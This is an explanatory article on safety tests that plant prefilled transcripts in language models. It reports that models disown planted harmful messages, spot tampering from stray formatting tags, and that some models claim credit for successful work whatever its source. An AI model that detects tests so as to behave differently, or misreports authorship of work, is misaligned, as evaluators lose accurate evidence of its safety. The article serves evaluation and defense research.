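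The problem could be larger in tests of serious misbehavior. Wang and colleagues tested whether models would continue a harmful course of action by giving them transcripts in which an assistant had already begun it. When asked afterward, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages in 88% of cases. A developer might therefore overestimate how safe the model would be after taking such actions itself. But the researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 misbehaving this way on its own, so they could not check whether it would disown those too.

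Models can also detect planted transcripts from accidental clues. In one set of coding transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages were not its own, and removing the tags changed the results. Some models were also more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, regardless of who had done it.

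Models rarely mention tampering unless asked about it. In a test with 14 models, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on replaced messages when the researchers just asked them to continue. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by four of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), had already described the ability to detect tampering as inconsistent and shallow. If a model doesn't mention tampering in a transcript, that is therefore weak evidence that it detected none.

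Prefill detection is probably a smaller problem for the published tests of RECAP, because they used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and small models tend to be worse at recognizing prefills. The RECAP model also reconsidered its reasoning more often on jailbreaks with no planted text, which prefill detection can't explain. Tests on the largest models need more care. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* discusses assistant prefill as a separate risk area, and Wang and colleagues recommend that developers also track whether their models recognize prefills.

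Evaluators should report detection of tampering separately from resistance to it, and should make planted text more realistic. Flawed traces sampled from the model under test, as in the prefill test of Self-ReSET, are probably harder for that model to recognize as planted than another model's writing. Evaluators also need to ask the model about untouched traces, because a model that disowns every trace would otherwise appear to detect every prefill.

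A refusal that depends on the model detecting tampering still counts as protection in a test of security against attackers, but it is fragile because an attacker can copy the model's style. A provider that signs reasoning blocks can check where a trace came from without relying on the model.
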